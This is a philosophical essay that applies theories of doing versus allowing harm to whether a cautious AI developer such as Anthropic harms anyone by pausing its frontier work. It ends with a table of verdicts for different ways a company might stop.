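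Rickless's answer to the furnace case makes this harder to accept. He found an existing threat there, made up of the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold. If vulnerability to cold can be part of an existing threat while the house is still warm, it is not clear why vulnerability to falling cannot be part of one while the trap door is still closed. Rickless could reply that the weather was getting worse, whereas nothing was changing on the gallows. But then much depends on how we describe the situation before the barrier is removed. If rivals are already racing towards dangerous systems, their race is like the weather, but if they would become dangerous only once the careful company had left, its departure is more like opening the trap door.

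In *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. One of his two kinds of example involves people who act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place, or that someone will put one there. If a climber attempts a dangerous route because there is a net below, and a stranger then removes the net, the stranger seems to owe the climber a better justification than someone who never put up a net. His other kind of example, self-defence, has less bearing on a pause, but reliance could matter. If a government had put off regulating AI because it expected careful companies to stay in the lead, a company that knew this and paused would find its decision harder to justify than a company on which nobody had relied.

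### What would have happened without the agent

Another group of tests ignores both actions and sequences, and counts an agent as merely allowing a harm if it would have happened in the agent's absence. A swimmer who drowns far from shore would have drowned even if the person watching from the beach had never been born, so the watcher merely allowed the death. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does more than allow the death, because the swimmer would otherwise have lived.

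This is very close to the comparison Dario Amodei makes when he says that a company run as he intends could make AI less dangerous than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. If he is right, less careful developers would have led and caused a catastrophe without Anthropic. If they cause that catastrophe after Anthropic stops, it would also have happened had the company never existed, so by this test Anthropic only allows it. The belief that makes a pause seem harmful therefore also implies that the pause only allows the harm. If Amodei is wrong, and Anthropic has made AI more dangerous by speeding up its development, some of the harm that followed a pause would not have happened without the company. The test would then imply that Anthropic had done that part of the harm, because of what it did before the pause.

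Shelly Kagan objected to tests of this kind with a story about two brothers. The elder is king. The younger has wasted his inheritance and asks the king for food, but the king refuses and his brother starves. If the elder had never existed, the younger would have been king and had plenty to eat, so the test implies that the king harmed him. Yet the king clearly only let him starve. The king's existence affected his brother's fate by keeping him from the throne, which has nothing to do with how the king treated him.

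A company could be in the king's position. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders, staff and investors might have built another cautious company, and that company might have stayed at the frontier. By the existence test, Anthropic would then do harm by stopping, merely because it had taken the other company's place. Nobody can say what that other company would have done, and the answer does not seem relevant to whether Anthropic does harm by stopping.

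One way to repair the test is to imagine that the agent exists but temporarily cannot act, as if asleep. If the king had fallen into a trance, his brother would still have starved, so the king allows the death. If a company's whole staff fell asleep, it would train no more models and its rivals would take the lead, so a company that stops also allows harm. The repaired test fits these cases, but every version of the absence test has trouble when someone else is ready to do the same harm.

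Kagan also considered asking whether the harm would have happened if the agent had not behaved exactly as they did. This test does not distinguish doing harm from allowing it. If I had not stood by while a swimmer drowned, the swimmer would have lived, so by this test I did harm.

Showing that a company makes a difference therefore does not show that it would do harm by leaving. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, makes this point about medicine. Writing an order not to resuscitate a patient is an act that may decide whether the patient lives or dies, but even people who think that withdrawing treatment is killing do not think that writing the order is. Bronner also considers a doctor who is stopping a gunshot victim's bleeding with her fingers and removes them because the victim demands that she stop touching him. He dies because of her act, but she has only stopped preventing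 his death. The victim's demand may be affecting our judgment here, but the villagers make no demand in Bronner's example of a boy with his finger in a cracking dike. Bronner says that if the boy pulls his finger out, he allows them to drown.

A company that pauses may still be responsible for harm that it only allowed. Bennett thought it was confused to treat failing to prevent a harm like having had nothing to do with it. Unlike a company that never existed, a company that pauses has made a choice, and we can ask whether it was a good one.

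### Stopping as an act and as no longer acting

Most of these tests imply that a company that simply stops training stronger models allows harm. But that result depends on describing the barrier as something the company does, so that a company that stops training has merely not done more of it. Amodei's argument is partly about something the company has, which is its position at the frontier and the influence that comes with it. If that position is the barrier, a company that stops has given it up, and that sounds much more like taking away a net.

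Bennett noticed that it can be unclear whether something happened because a person did one thing or because he did not do another. Staying at home last night, for example, is the same thing as not going out. He imagined a verb, "ose", meaning to not close a gate. We could then say that an accident happened because the crossing keeper osed the gate, and his inaction would sound like an action. The verbs "paused", "halted" and "withdrew" already make it sound as if a company did something, though they may describe the same months as "trained no new models".

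The problem remains if we combine the absence test with Quinn's, as Woollard suggests. She asks whether the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour would still have been true without the agent, rather than whether the harm would still have happened. If a man who pulled a trigger had never existed, it would not be true that he pulled it, so pulling it was an action. If a company that halted its training had never existed, it would still be true that it trained no new models this year, but not that it halted its training. Quinn could answer that the halt explains the harm only by explaining the lack of new models. That answer works if the barrier is the training, but is much less convincing if the barrier is the company's position.

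Bennett's test does not depend on the choice of verb, but it does depend on arrangements that seem hardly more important. A LessWrong writer remarks in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* that if cancelling a donation is more serious than never making one, people should be careful about setting up automatic payments. Two companies might have the same rivals and the same influence over them, but at one, frontier work continues each quarter unless the board cancels it, while at the other, it ends unless the board renews it. If the work stops at both on the same day, the board that cancelled it did one of the few things that would have ended it, so by Bennett's test that board did harm. The board that let the work lapse did one of the many things that would have ended it, so it only allowed harm. Foot would treat the boards alike, as she treated the respirator that someone must turn on each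 morning. But anyone who agrees with Lippert-Rasmussen that enabling harm is harder to justify still has to decide whether each board removed a barrier or merely declined to provide one. The rivals gain equally from either decision, and it is hard to believe that a renewal clause could settle whether a company has harmed people or failed to protect them.

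## Accounts that ask whose protection it is and whether it runs by itself

The important fact for Jeff McMahan is that the board that cancelled its frontier work and the board that let it lapse were both ending something their own company had been doing. When someone takes away a protection, he asks who provided it, whether it still depended on that person, and whether it had started to work.

### McMahan's rule

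Woollard states McMahan's 1993 rule precisely in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. Someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if they provided it and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. Otherwise, they do harm. A protection is self-sustaining if it needs no further effort or resources from its provider, and operative if it is already holding the harm back.

McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, explained the idea behind the rule with a failed rescue. A swimmer tries to haul a drowning man to shore, but the man panics and claws at him until both are in danger. The swimmer shoves him away and swims off, and the man drowns. The shove was an action and the man died because of it, yet McMahan thought the swimmer only let him die. If the swimmer had never gone to help, he would have let the man die, and McMahan found it absurd that trying first could make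 him a killer. People who withdraw help they are still giving have stopped saving someone, which is a way of not saving them. This does not apply to someone who removes another person's help, because they were never doing the saving.

The help must still be going on, however. In one of McMahan's cases, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before any poison reaches the water supply. Years later he removes the seal, and the poison kills someone. McMahan holds that the worker does harm, because the seal he provided had long needed nothing more from him. He compares the worker to a rescuer who brings a drowning man to shore, then carries him back out and leaves him there. But Bronner's boy with his finger in the dike protects people only as long as he stands there, so McMahan's rule gives the same verdict as Bronner's.

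The table applies the rule to both cases and to the four standard ones. A dash marks a question whose answer would not change the verdict.

| Case | Did the remover provide the protection? | Is it self-sustaining? | Is it operative? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impoverished Village | Yes | — | No | Allowing harm |
| Hospital | Yes | No | — | Allowing harm |
| Burning Building (enemy) | No | — | — | Doing harm |
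| Gallows | No, if someone else owns the trap door | — | — | Doing harm |
| Boy at the dike | Yes | No | — | Allowing harm |
| Worker at the pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doing harm |

In Hospital, the respirator may run for hours without anyone touching it, but McMahan still counts the help as continuing because it draws on resources that properly belong to the provider, which for him include money, possessions, political power and influence. While the respirator keeps one patient alive, the hospital cannot use it to treat another. The firefighter's net, by contrast, stays up without further help. McMahan's rule gives the judgment he wants about the firefighter only because the jumper has not yet reached the net.

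The doctor who unplugs a patient may not be the one who plugged him in, so McMahan also allows one person to act for another. In a case he takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a woman's kidneys are keeping alive a violinist whose own have failed. McMahan thinks that if she disconnects herself, she lets the violinist die. If she cannot reach the switch and asks a doctor to flip it, he thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the doctor kills the violinist, because the doctor is carrying out her decision. When two doctors share a patient in shifts, either may withdraw what the other began, because both act as the physician in charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this allowance is also meant to explain why it does not matter which of two firefighters moves the net.

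McMahan's allowance removes the difficulty that Quinn's account had with a chief executive who orders engineers to stop work. On McMahan's view, the executive, the board and the engineers can all act for the company that provided the protection, and so can a new chief executive, as the successor in the role. But a government that closed one careful company and left its rivals alone would do harm by McMahan's rule, because it would be removing a protection it had not provided, without acting for the company. A rival that bought the company in order to close it would be harder to classify. It would be the legal successor, but it would be pursuing its own ends, much as the jumper's enemy did.

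### Applying the rule to a company that stops

Suppose Anthropic is right that a cautious developer's frontier work holds back less careful rivals. That developer then provides at least part of the protection, whether or not it means to. McMahan imagines a boat whose prow pushes an unconscious man towards shore without the owner's knowledge. If the owner notices and drops anchor to go fishing, he lets the man die, because he has stopped saving him. A company that slowed its rivals only by winning their customers would be in the owner's position. Other people also contribute, such as employees at other companies who adopt its safety techniques, but a company that simply stops withdraws only its own share.

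The protection also needs constant effort. A lead of a few months will soon disappear unless the company keeps renewing it. The company's influence over what recruits and customers expect would probably fade more slowly. Some of its work might last without it, such as the techniques it has published and the laws that Anthropic says its first policy helped to shape. But a company that merely stops training leaves these in place, as it does any protection that needs nothing more from it. To do harm in the way the worker did at the pipe, a company would have to go further, for example by withdrawing finished safety tools that others relied on.

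It is hard to say whether the protection is working yet, because Anthropic's concern is largely about systems that nobody has built. The answer does not matter here, because a provider can withdraw a protection that is not self-sustaining without doing harm, even if the protection is fully operative. The answer would matter for something like a finished defensive system that the company had not yet released. If the company scrapped that system, it would only allow harm, as the man does when he phones his accountant.

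On McMahan's account, it also doesn't matter whether the rivals have begun their dangerous work. Philippa Foot thought that one can allow a death only if some threat is already under way, but McMahan disagreed. He holds that parents who go on holiday and leave their baby to starve let it die, even though they start no threatening sequence and none was under way before they left. In his view, the baby's own helplessness is enough of a threat. His general analysis requires only "some antecedent probability" that the victim will die whatever the agent does, so it can also cover a company whose departure merely raises the odds of a catastrophe.

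The verdict on a plain halt is therefore that the company allows harm. This assumes that the danger arose independently of the company. McMahan adds a qualification for people who protect others from a threat they created themselves. If a man accidentally knocks someone into the water and then does not rescue them, the failure to rescue is in itself only letting die, but it allows the earlier blow to become a killing. A company would be in a similar position when it stopped if its own releases had started the rivals racing.

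McMahan also argues that someone who takes a fish from the sea, puts it in a tank and later drains the tank has done more than let it die, because the fish did not depend on him until he moved it. The same could be said of a company that paused frontier AI work after persuading a government to rely on it rather than build its own defences.

### Persson and Savulescu's objection

The best-known critique of McMahan's treatment of withdrawn aid is *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, by Ingmar Persson of the University of Gothenburg and Julian Savulescu of Oxford. They propose that you let something happen when you choose not to make a change that would prevent it. On this view, unplugging a respirator is a change, so whoever unplugs it causes the death, even if the machine is theirs. They also deny that the difference between causing a death and letting someone die matters morally.

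They mainly object that McMahan's rule depends on which resources "properly belong" to the provider. They take this to mean resources the provider may rightfully use, so they suspect him of sorting cases by what he finds permissible. They also find it strange that a provider lets something happen whatever he does. If he leaves the respirator running, he lets the patient live, and if he switches it off, McMahan says he lets the patient die. In another example, a man removes all the fish from an aquarium that he has always supplied with water. He bred all of them except one, which slipped in from the sea. McMahan would have to say that the man kills the sea fish and lets the others die.

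McMahan replied in *On Harming and Killing* (2005) that owning something is different from being permitted to take it back. Suppose you let a poor man live in your mansion, wear your clothes and use your limousine, and you promised his mother that you would support him for another six months. If you turn him out early, you act wrongly, but you only stop shielding him from his poverty and do not make him poor. If you stop him from stealing a third person's wallet, you act permissibly, but McMahan thinks you cause him to remain poor, because the money was not yours. So McMahan does not decide whether you cause the man's poverty by whether your act is permissible.

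McMahan also changed his view of a case in which a thief has your kidney removed and put into his own body, and lives with it for a considerable time. He had thought that if you took it back you would merely let the thief die, since the kidney was still yours. He now agreed with his critics that you would kill him. Although you own the kidney, the thief possesses it so securely that you are no longer saving him. Help therefore becomes self-sustaining when the person who needs it has stable possession of it, whoever has the legal right to it.

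McMahan answers the charge that he sorts cases by permissibility, but his rule still depends on what belongs to whom, which is partly a moral question. This matters less for a company that stops than for a doctor. Nobody could have stable possession of a company's lead, as the thief does of the kidney, because the lead would disappear if the company did.

Persson and Savulescu's own test gives the same result. They compare two people sheltering from a blizzard, one who causes his own death by walking out into the cold and one who lets himself die by staying inside and no longer feeding the fire. A company that finishes its current model and does not train another resembles the second person. Interrupting a training run is more like walking out, since the run would have continued without any further decision, but on their view that difference has no moral importance.

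### The gallows with the agent's own trap door

McMahan's account has trouble with a hanging in which the person who pulls the lever also owns the trap door. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trap door then depends on the continued use of the agent's resources, so it may not count as self-sustaining, and the agent would merely allow the hanging. But almost everyone would say that the agent killed the man.

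McMahan's qualification about self-made threats may cover the ordinary executioner, who belongs to the group that put the man on the trap door and tied the noose. It does not cover a theatre owner who finds that criminals have stood a man on his stage with a rope around his neck, and who opens his own trap door for a rehearsal. The owner did not create the threat, and he is withdrawing the use of his own floor.

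McMahan could also appeal to the idea of stable possession. The floor would go on holding the man up if its owner died, so perhaps it is self-sustaining after all, and opening it does harm. But the respirator in Hospital would also keep running if the doctor died, so McMahan needs to explain why the patient is still receiving help while the man on the stage is not. He could say that a respirator needs power and maintenance, but it would be odd if a death on the gallows counted as a killing only because wood needs less upkeep.

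Self-sustaining protection can mean either protection that needs no further action from the provider or protection that no longer uses the provider's resources. These definitions give different answers about the trap door and the respirator, but frontier work isn't self-sustaining under either, because it uses a company's money and computers and stops if nobody does it. The theatre owner case is therefore a serious problem for McMahan's rule, but not much of one for its verdict on a plain halt.

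### Woollard's chain of facts

Woollard would reach her verdict on the theatre owner differently. Her 2015 book adds what her earlier proposal lacked, an account of what makes something part of the sequence leading to a harm. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains that this account relies on substantial facts, which are facts about some change or addition to the world. Positive facts, such as that a car rolled down a slope, are substantial, but negative facts, such as that there was no rock in the car's path, are substantial only if they go against what we normally take for granted.

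People do harm, on this account, when an unbroken chain of substantial facts connects their behaviour to the harm. If a man pushes a car and it rolls over a cliff, every fact in the chain is positive and therefore substantial. If the car is already rolling and he moves a rock out of its way, the chain from his action to the driver's death includes the absence of a rock. That absence is not substantial, because slopes usually have no rock in the right place, so the chain is broken and the man allows the death. Foot's actor who fails to turn up does harm, because everyone takes it for granted that actors come to their own performances, which makes his absence substantial.

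Who owns a barrier can affect whether its absence counts as part of the sequence leading to harm. In Woollard's *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), Victor is trapped on a hillside, and his car stands between him and a rolling boulder. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder crushes Victor. Woollard thinks that Bob does harm, since we take it for granted that other people will leave alone the property we are using, but that he would merely allow harm if the car were his own. Blair adds that a barrier's absence also counts as part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to a third party who had authorised its use to protect the victim, or if the victim had a claim to it that was not based on need.

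An account based on a chain of facts suits companies better than one based on physical forces. Woollard points out that enacting a law or sending money by Internet banking can be part of an unbroken sequence, and she criticises Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland for explaining such sequences partly through energy and momentum. A company's lead over its rivals transfers no energy, but the fact that it is absent can still help explain a catastrophe.

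When a cautious developer stops training, the catastrophe that follows depends on the absence of a careful company at the frontier. The company's staff, computers and money are ordinarily its own, so on Woollard's account it normally allows harm rather than doing it, as Bob does when he drives away his own car. Stopping would count as doing harm if we normally took the presence of a careful company for granted, or if the public had the right kind of claim to its protection.

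It is awkward for the difference between doing and allowing harm to depend on what we take for granted. Blair imagines a war in which one side has for years used bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air. People there are no longer surprised when someone suffocates, so the lack of oxygen is no longer substantial, and whoever sets off the next bomb seems merely to allow the deaths. The same could happen with pauses. The first leading company's absence might be as surprising as the missing actor's, but after several companies had stopped, another's absence would surprise nobody. It is hard to believe that the first company did harm and the last only allowed it. Woollard could answer that the relevant presuppositions are about what people are entitled to expect, not how often something happens. But then we would need to know whether anyone is entitled to expect a company to keep building dangerous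 systems.

In another of Blair's objections, a man pushes a car, which sets off a landslide as it rolls. The landslide carries away the rock that would have stopped the car. Because the push leads to the driver's death partly by removing the rock, the man seems only to allow the death, though he plainly kills the driver. In reply, Woollard suggested a useful test, which is to ask what would have happened if the rock had gone missing for some other reason. The driver's death would still have depended on the push. But when a man merely moves a rock that would have vanished anyway, the death does not depend on him.

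We can ask the same thing about a company. If its lead had disappeared for some unrelated reason, would the catastrophe still have depended on anything the company did as it stopped? The answer is no if the company only stopped training, but it could well be yes if the company also sold its best models to a careless rival.

Blair doubts that Woollard's reply is enough, because even a stabbing kills through an absence, the lack of blood reaching the brain. If the blood had stopped flowing for some other reason, the death would not have depended on the knife. Woollard can say that we take the flow of blood for granted, but Blair answers that we would not where stabbings were common. The test therefore probably works better for recognising a company that has done something besides stopping than as a general definition of doing harm.

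### Could a company's lead belong to the public?

Someone might argue that a cautious company's lead is not its own, because public money or public trust helped to build it. On Woollard's account, pausing could then be like Bob driving off in Victor's car.

If something belongs to me, on her account, other people may not take or alter it without my consent, and I do not have to give it up whenever somebody else needs it more. Need alone therefore cannot make the lead public property, just as a jumper does not own a net because he needs it. People may badly need a barrier against reckless developers, and that may be a strong reason for the company to continue, but it does not make the barrier theirs.

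The public could have a claim to the protection if the government had paid for it. Suppose a government paid a company to keep a well-protected system at the frontier for five years, and the company stopped after two. The public's claim would rest on the agreement rather than on need, so stopping could count as doing harm. Research grants and ordinary government purchases of AI services would not create such a claim, because the government would already have received what it paid for, or would be owed something other than the company's staying at the frontier.

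McMahan and Woollard may disagree about public trust. McMahan's mansion owner breaks a promise when he turns the poor man out, which makes his conduct wrong but doesn't make it a case of doing harm. If a promise can give someone a claim that is not based on need, Woollard might have to say that breaking it does harm. A company that paused after promising the public to stay at the frontier would then be doing harm on Woollard's account and allowing it on McMahan's. A company that only announces that it does frontier work for the sake of safety has made a weaker commitment, since it has given a motive without promising to continue. Anthropic's policy promises delay in some circumstances, which is a commitment to pause rather than to continue.

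The argument from public ownership also has a consequence its supporters may not want. If the lead belonged to the public, the public would decide what to do with it and could tell the company to give it up, so a company that stopped with the public's agreement would not be taking anything from people against their will. If a company instead cited public ownership as its reason to carry on, without asking the public, it would have to explain why it alone was deciding how to use the lead.

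## Accounts that make enabling harm a third category

McMahan and Woollard use ownership to sort cases of removing a barrier into doing harm and allowing harm. Other philosophers reject this division and add a third category, enabling harm. They argue that taking away a net is too unlike both pushing a boulder and driving past a trapped man to belong with either. They disagree about what counts as enabling harm and how bad it is. None of them applied their accounts to AI.

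### Preventing someone from being saved

Matthew Hanser proposed such a category in 1999 and called it preventing people from being saved. If someone moves a rock that was about to stop a car from going over a cliff, Hanser holds that this person neither kills the driver nor lets the driver die. He argues that letting someone die means failing to prevent the death, which poorly describes a person who actively obstructed a rescue.

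Hanser thinks that moving the rock, like killing, harms the driver and infringes a right against interference. Yet he considers it no more objectionable than letting the driver die, other things being equal. Foot and Quinn said that killing is worse than letting die because rights against interference are stronger than rights to help. If Hanser is right, their explanation is at best incomplete, since one way of infringing a right against interference is no worse than withholding help.

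According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanser thinks that preventing someone from being saved is worse than allowing harm if the person who takes away the resources the victim needs does not own them. On this view, the jumper's enemy behaves worse than someone who never put up a net, because the net he took away was not his.

A cautious developer that stopped alone would be withdrawing its own staff, money and computers, which by Hanser's standard is morally on a par with allowing harm. The company may not even be preventing anyone from being saved, because it would be giving up its own rescue effort rather than obstructing someone else's. An advantage of Hanser's view is that it makes no moral difference which category the withdrawal falls into. A board that cancels frontier work and a board that lets it lapse might belong in different categories, but neither would need a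 better justification than the other.

Hanser adds that someone who moves the rock harms the driver even if another person would certainly have moved it otherwise. If stopping frontier AI work belonged in his category, a company could not excuse itself by saying that its investors were about to end the work anyway.

### Denying resources

Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, argues that denying people resources is morally distinct from ordinary cases of doing and allowing harm. He thinks this holds whether or not such denials also count as doings or allowings, so he doesn't need to settle that question.

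Hall gives two reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, whether someone may take away a respirator or a net depends largely on who has a right to it, whereas we can usually judge a stabbing, or a failure to rescue a drowning man, without asking that. Hall also thinks that the rule against stabbing people comes from rights they would have without any government, but that the rules about denying resources do not, because a political society can decide how to distribute resources.

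This could mean, for example, that a company that pipes water to a town may be free to close the valve and sell its pipes if the households have no right to the water. If the law gives them a right to a continued supply, closing the valve wrongs them, even though the act and the resulting thirst are the same.

On this view, the law could change the moral character of a pause. If a legislature required frontier developers to maintain certain protections, a company that stopped without permission might be denying people something they had a right to. Without such a rule, the company would seem free to use its computers for something else. Woollard holds that people's need for a barrier does not make it theirs, but a legislature could reasonably consider need when deciding what rights to give people.

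However, frontier work also depends on researchers' labour, and the right not to be forced to work seems to be one that people would have without a government. If the researchers themselves refused to train a more dangerous model, they would be declining to help, and it would be odd to say that they were denying anyone a resource.

### Acting without a complete causal process

In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland defend enabling harm as a third category, in reply to columnists and politicians who had accused rich countries of killing people through trade policy. They begin with clear cases. A rich country that bombs a poor one does harm. If we discovered badly off people on Venus and did nothing for them, we would only fail to prevent harm.

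The bombing has two features that the neglect of Venus lacks. One is a *relevant action*, meaning that something the country did explains how it was relevant to the deaths. The other is a *complete causal process*, an unbroken sequence of events linking that action to the deaths. People enable harm when there is a relevant action but no complete causal process. John enables harm when he takes away the rock that would have stopped the cart, because no complete causal process leads from him through the cart to Tom. A tariff that keeps farmers in a poor country from selling their food abroad also enables harm. People there die because the trade that would have lifted them out of poverty never takes place.

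Barry and Øverland use three cases to show that the category of enabling harm matters morally. In each, a runaway cart will crush one of your limbs unless you put a large rock in front of it.

- In the allowing case, another cart is about to kill Sue, and you could use the rock to save her instead. They think you may protect your limb.
- In the doing case, the only place where the rock would protect you is a ditch in which someone is sitting, and the rock would crush his skull. Protecting your limb is plainly impermissible.
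- In the enabling case, the rock is already lying where it will stop Sue's cart. They think that taking it is also plainly impermissible, though arguably less wrong than crushing the man in the ditch.

They conclude that people may have to bear much more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, though less than to avoid doing it. They also think it seems permissible to enable one death to prevent two, which could matter to a company that stops because its own systems are dangerous. Woollard thinks it is unclear whether you must leave the rock where it is. If she is right, the rock case does little to separate enabling harm from allowing it.

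Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives a further reason for separating enabling harm from merely failing to prevent it. People who do or enable harm normally "give rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been spared if those people had been absent. Tom can tell John that he would have been fine if John had stayed at home, but he could not say that to someone who merely failed to put a rock in the cart's way.

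### Whether stopping is a relevant action

If a catastrophe followed a pause, Barry and Øverland would ask how the company was relevant to it. The answer might be that the company did not train the models that would have held its rivals back, in which case it only allowed harm. But, as with Quinn's test, the answer could also be that the company halted its training, which sounds like an action.

Woollard raises a general form of this difficulty. If her husband asks how she came to be late collecting her children, the answer might be that she was playing with a puppy. That is an action, although all she has done to the children is fail to collect them. Barry and Øverland avoid the simplest version of the problem because they ask how a person was relevant to the harm, not how the person allowed it. But Woollard objects that they never explain how to pick out the relevant fact about someone's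 behaviour, or what makes it a fact about doing something. The board's meetings seem comparable to playing with the puppy, but the definition leaves open whether the halt is too.

The idea of giving rise to cost is a better guide here because it amounts to the absence test. By that test, a company that only stops an effort does not give rise to cost, unless its earlier work made the rivals more dangerous. John does give rise to cost, because the rock would have stayed in place without him.

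One of Barry and Øverland's examples is closer to a pause than the cart is, because the agent is the barrier. Sue sees that a gunman is about to shoot in her direction. She ducks, and the bullet kills Bill, who is standing behind her. Barry and Øverland count this as enabling harm because Sue removes herself as an obstacle. But they think she need not stand still, and they doubt that she has to make a substantially greater sacrifice to protect Bill than a bystander would.

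The absence test helps explain this, because the bullet would have hit Bill even if Sue had not been there. It also creates a problem for Barry, who distinguishes enabling from allowing by saying that enablers give rise to cost and allowers do not. Either Sue only allows harm, or some enablers do not give rise to cost. Either way, her obligations are close to a bystander's.

A company that stops alone resembles Sue, since it was holding back the harm by being where it was. Someone who insists that stopping is a relevant action should therefore treat it as one of the mildest forms of enabling. Sue ducks to save her own life, while the company might stop to protect other people from its systems. Barry and Øverland discuss a similar case, in which you grab a shopping cart to keep a friend's child out of the path of an arrow, and the arrow kills Bill instead. They think this is permissible. A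 company that stopped merely to save money would have a much weaker reason than you or Sue, but we could judge it roughly as we would judge a bystander who would not pay for a rescue.

### The dispute over ownership

Woollard also objects that Barry and Øverland treat three groups of cases as one: cases that people find hard to classify, cases in which someone removes a barrier, and cases in which no intact sequence links an action to the harm. She thinks Bob does harm when he drives Victor's car out of the boulder's path, so she puts that case in the second group but not the third. If she is right, someone who removes a barrier may be doing harm, not merely enabling it.

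She supports this with another version of the snakebite case. If Bob has been bitten and must drive to hospital at once, she thinks he may take his own car, even though Victor is sheltering behind it, but not Victor's car.

Barry replies that Bob enables harm whichever car he takes, and that one instance of enabling can be much worse than another. Taking Victor's car also violates Victor's property rights, and Bob loses more by leaving his own car behind. We accept such differences within the other categories, since letting someone die when you could easily save them is worse than letting them die when saving them would mean losing both legs.

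Barry also thinks property rights should not help decide whether someone does harm. Philosophers want to know whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and nobody disputes that violating property rights makes conduct worse, other things being equal. If the distinction depended on property rights, some of its moral importance would be built into its definition. This is a reasonable objection to Woollard's method, but it does not answer her question about how to identify a relevant action.

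The disagreement about ownership matters little when a company stops its own work. Barry could say the company is in a better position than Bob would be if he took Victor's car, because it takes nobody's property. Woollard would say the company only allows harm, for the same reason. They would disagree more about a government that seized a careful company's computers while the company's rivals carried on. Woollard might say the government did harm, whereas Barry would probably say it enabled harm and violated property rights.

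### What people call enabling harm

Barry and colleagues wanted to know whether non-philosophers recognise a third category. The first of their three experiments was the one in which readers classified the stories about John and the cart as doing or allowing harm. For each of the other two, the researchers kept the same design and recruited 240 new people, again through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. There was also a fourth kind of story, in which John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's way.

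In the second experiment, readers could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, a new group rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom for the injury. As before, each story had one version in which John was at fault and one in which he was not.

| What John does | Chose "enabling harm" (John knew) | Chose "enabling harm" (could not have known) | Should compensate, 1–7 (John knew) | Should compensate, 1–7 (could not have known) |
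|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 13% | 53% | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Does not stop the cart | 20% | 17% | 4.27 | 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 53% | 77% | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Removes the rock | 37% | 63% | 5.87 | 2.50 |

Barry and colleagues take these results to show that people regard enabling harm as a distinct category. The evidence is fairly good for blocking Tom's escape but weaker for removing the rock, which is more like a pause. When John knew what would happen, 11 of 30 readers said that he enabled harm, 10 that he did harm and 9 that he allowed it.

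The answers about pushing also fit the theory poorly. A push has both a relevant action and a complete causal process, so the theory counts it as doing harm. But when John could not have known about Tom, 53% of readers called the push enabling harm and 33% called it doing harm. Perhaps many of them used "enabling" to mean causing harm without being at fault, which is not what Barry and Øverland mean by it.

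The answers about compensation suggest that fault matters in a different way. When John was at fault, readers thought he owed about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and significantly more than for failing to stop it. When he was not at fault, they thought he owed about as much for removing the rock as for failing to stop the cart, and significantly more for pushing it. So enabling harm resembled doing harm when John was to blame and allowing harm when he was not, rather than falling between the two, as Barry and Øverland's ranking of costs might lead one to expect. However, what someone owes after an injury is a different question from how much they must give up to avoid causing it.

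Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, reported two experiments in which people were more likely to describe behaviour as doing, and less likely to describe it as allowing, if it was morally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2020 study by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues with similar results for end-of-life decisions. This complicates any appeal to what people would say about a pause. Survey answers about whether a company did harm by pausing would probably depend heavily on whether people approved of the pause. People who thought it reckless would tend to say that the company did harm, while those who thought it brave would tend to say that the company allowed harm at most.

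The cart stories also leave out much of what makes a pause hard to classify. John never holds the cart back himself and then lets go, which would be the closest parallel to ending an effort. The cart has no driver who could choose to stop, and Tom's injury is certain once the rock is gone. In the versions where John is at fault, he knows about the danger and has an easy alternative. A company that paused might foresee the danger from its rivals and still have strong reasons to stop, so it would match neither version of John.

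A survey might still help to predict whether the public would blame a company that paused, or expect it to compensate victims. But the experiments cannot show whether the public would be right.

Work on the third category itself seems to have slowed. Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article in July 2025, and the most recent third-category account it discusses is Barry and Øverland's 2016 book. Some of the newer research it covers is about how far to trust our judgments. Colombo suggested in 2024 that the distinction between doing and allowing is a useful rule of thumb for spotting people who are especially responsible for a harm. He thought it reliable in standard cases but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. A company's decision to leave the frontier is unusual, and it is underdescribed until we know what the company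 does as it leaves.

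## How the manner of stopping changes the answer

A company can leave the frontier in several ways. It might stop training stronger models but keep its products and safety research. It might also withdraw a safety tool, standard or testing service that other developers rely on. Its computing capacity or staff might pass to a less careful rival. It might publish its model weights when it leaves, or pause only while it is in the lead.

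In some of these cases the company stops supplying a protection, while in others it removes one that was already finished or gives a rival the means to do damage. The table shows what each family of accounts implies if a catastrophe follows. The verdicts are again inferences, and they leave aside the rivals' free choices, which may reduce the company's share in the harm.

| What the company does | Removing a barrier is doing harm | Removing a barrier is allowing harm | It depends on whose barrier it is and whether it runs by itself | Enabling is a third category |
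|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts training only | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing, or mild enabling |
| Closes a safety service that it runs | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing, unless users have a claim to it | Allowing, or mild enabling |
| Disables a finished tool on others' machines | Doing | Allowing | Doing, or perhaps allowing if the company still owns it | Enabling, sometimes doing |
| Gives up leased computing capacity | Doing if it ends the lease early, allowing if the lease expires | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing, or mild enabling |
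| Hands capacity to a careless rival | Doing | Doing, if the rival would otherwise have stalled | Doing | Probably doing |
| Publishes its weights | Doing | Doing | Doing | Probably doing |
| Halts only while it leads | No harm to classify | No harm to classify | No harm to classify | No harm to classify |

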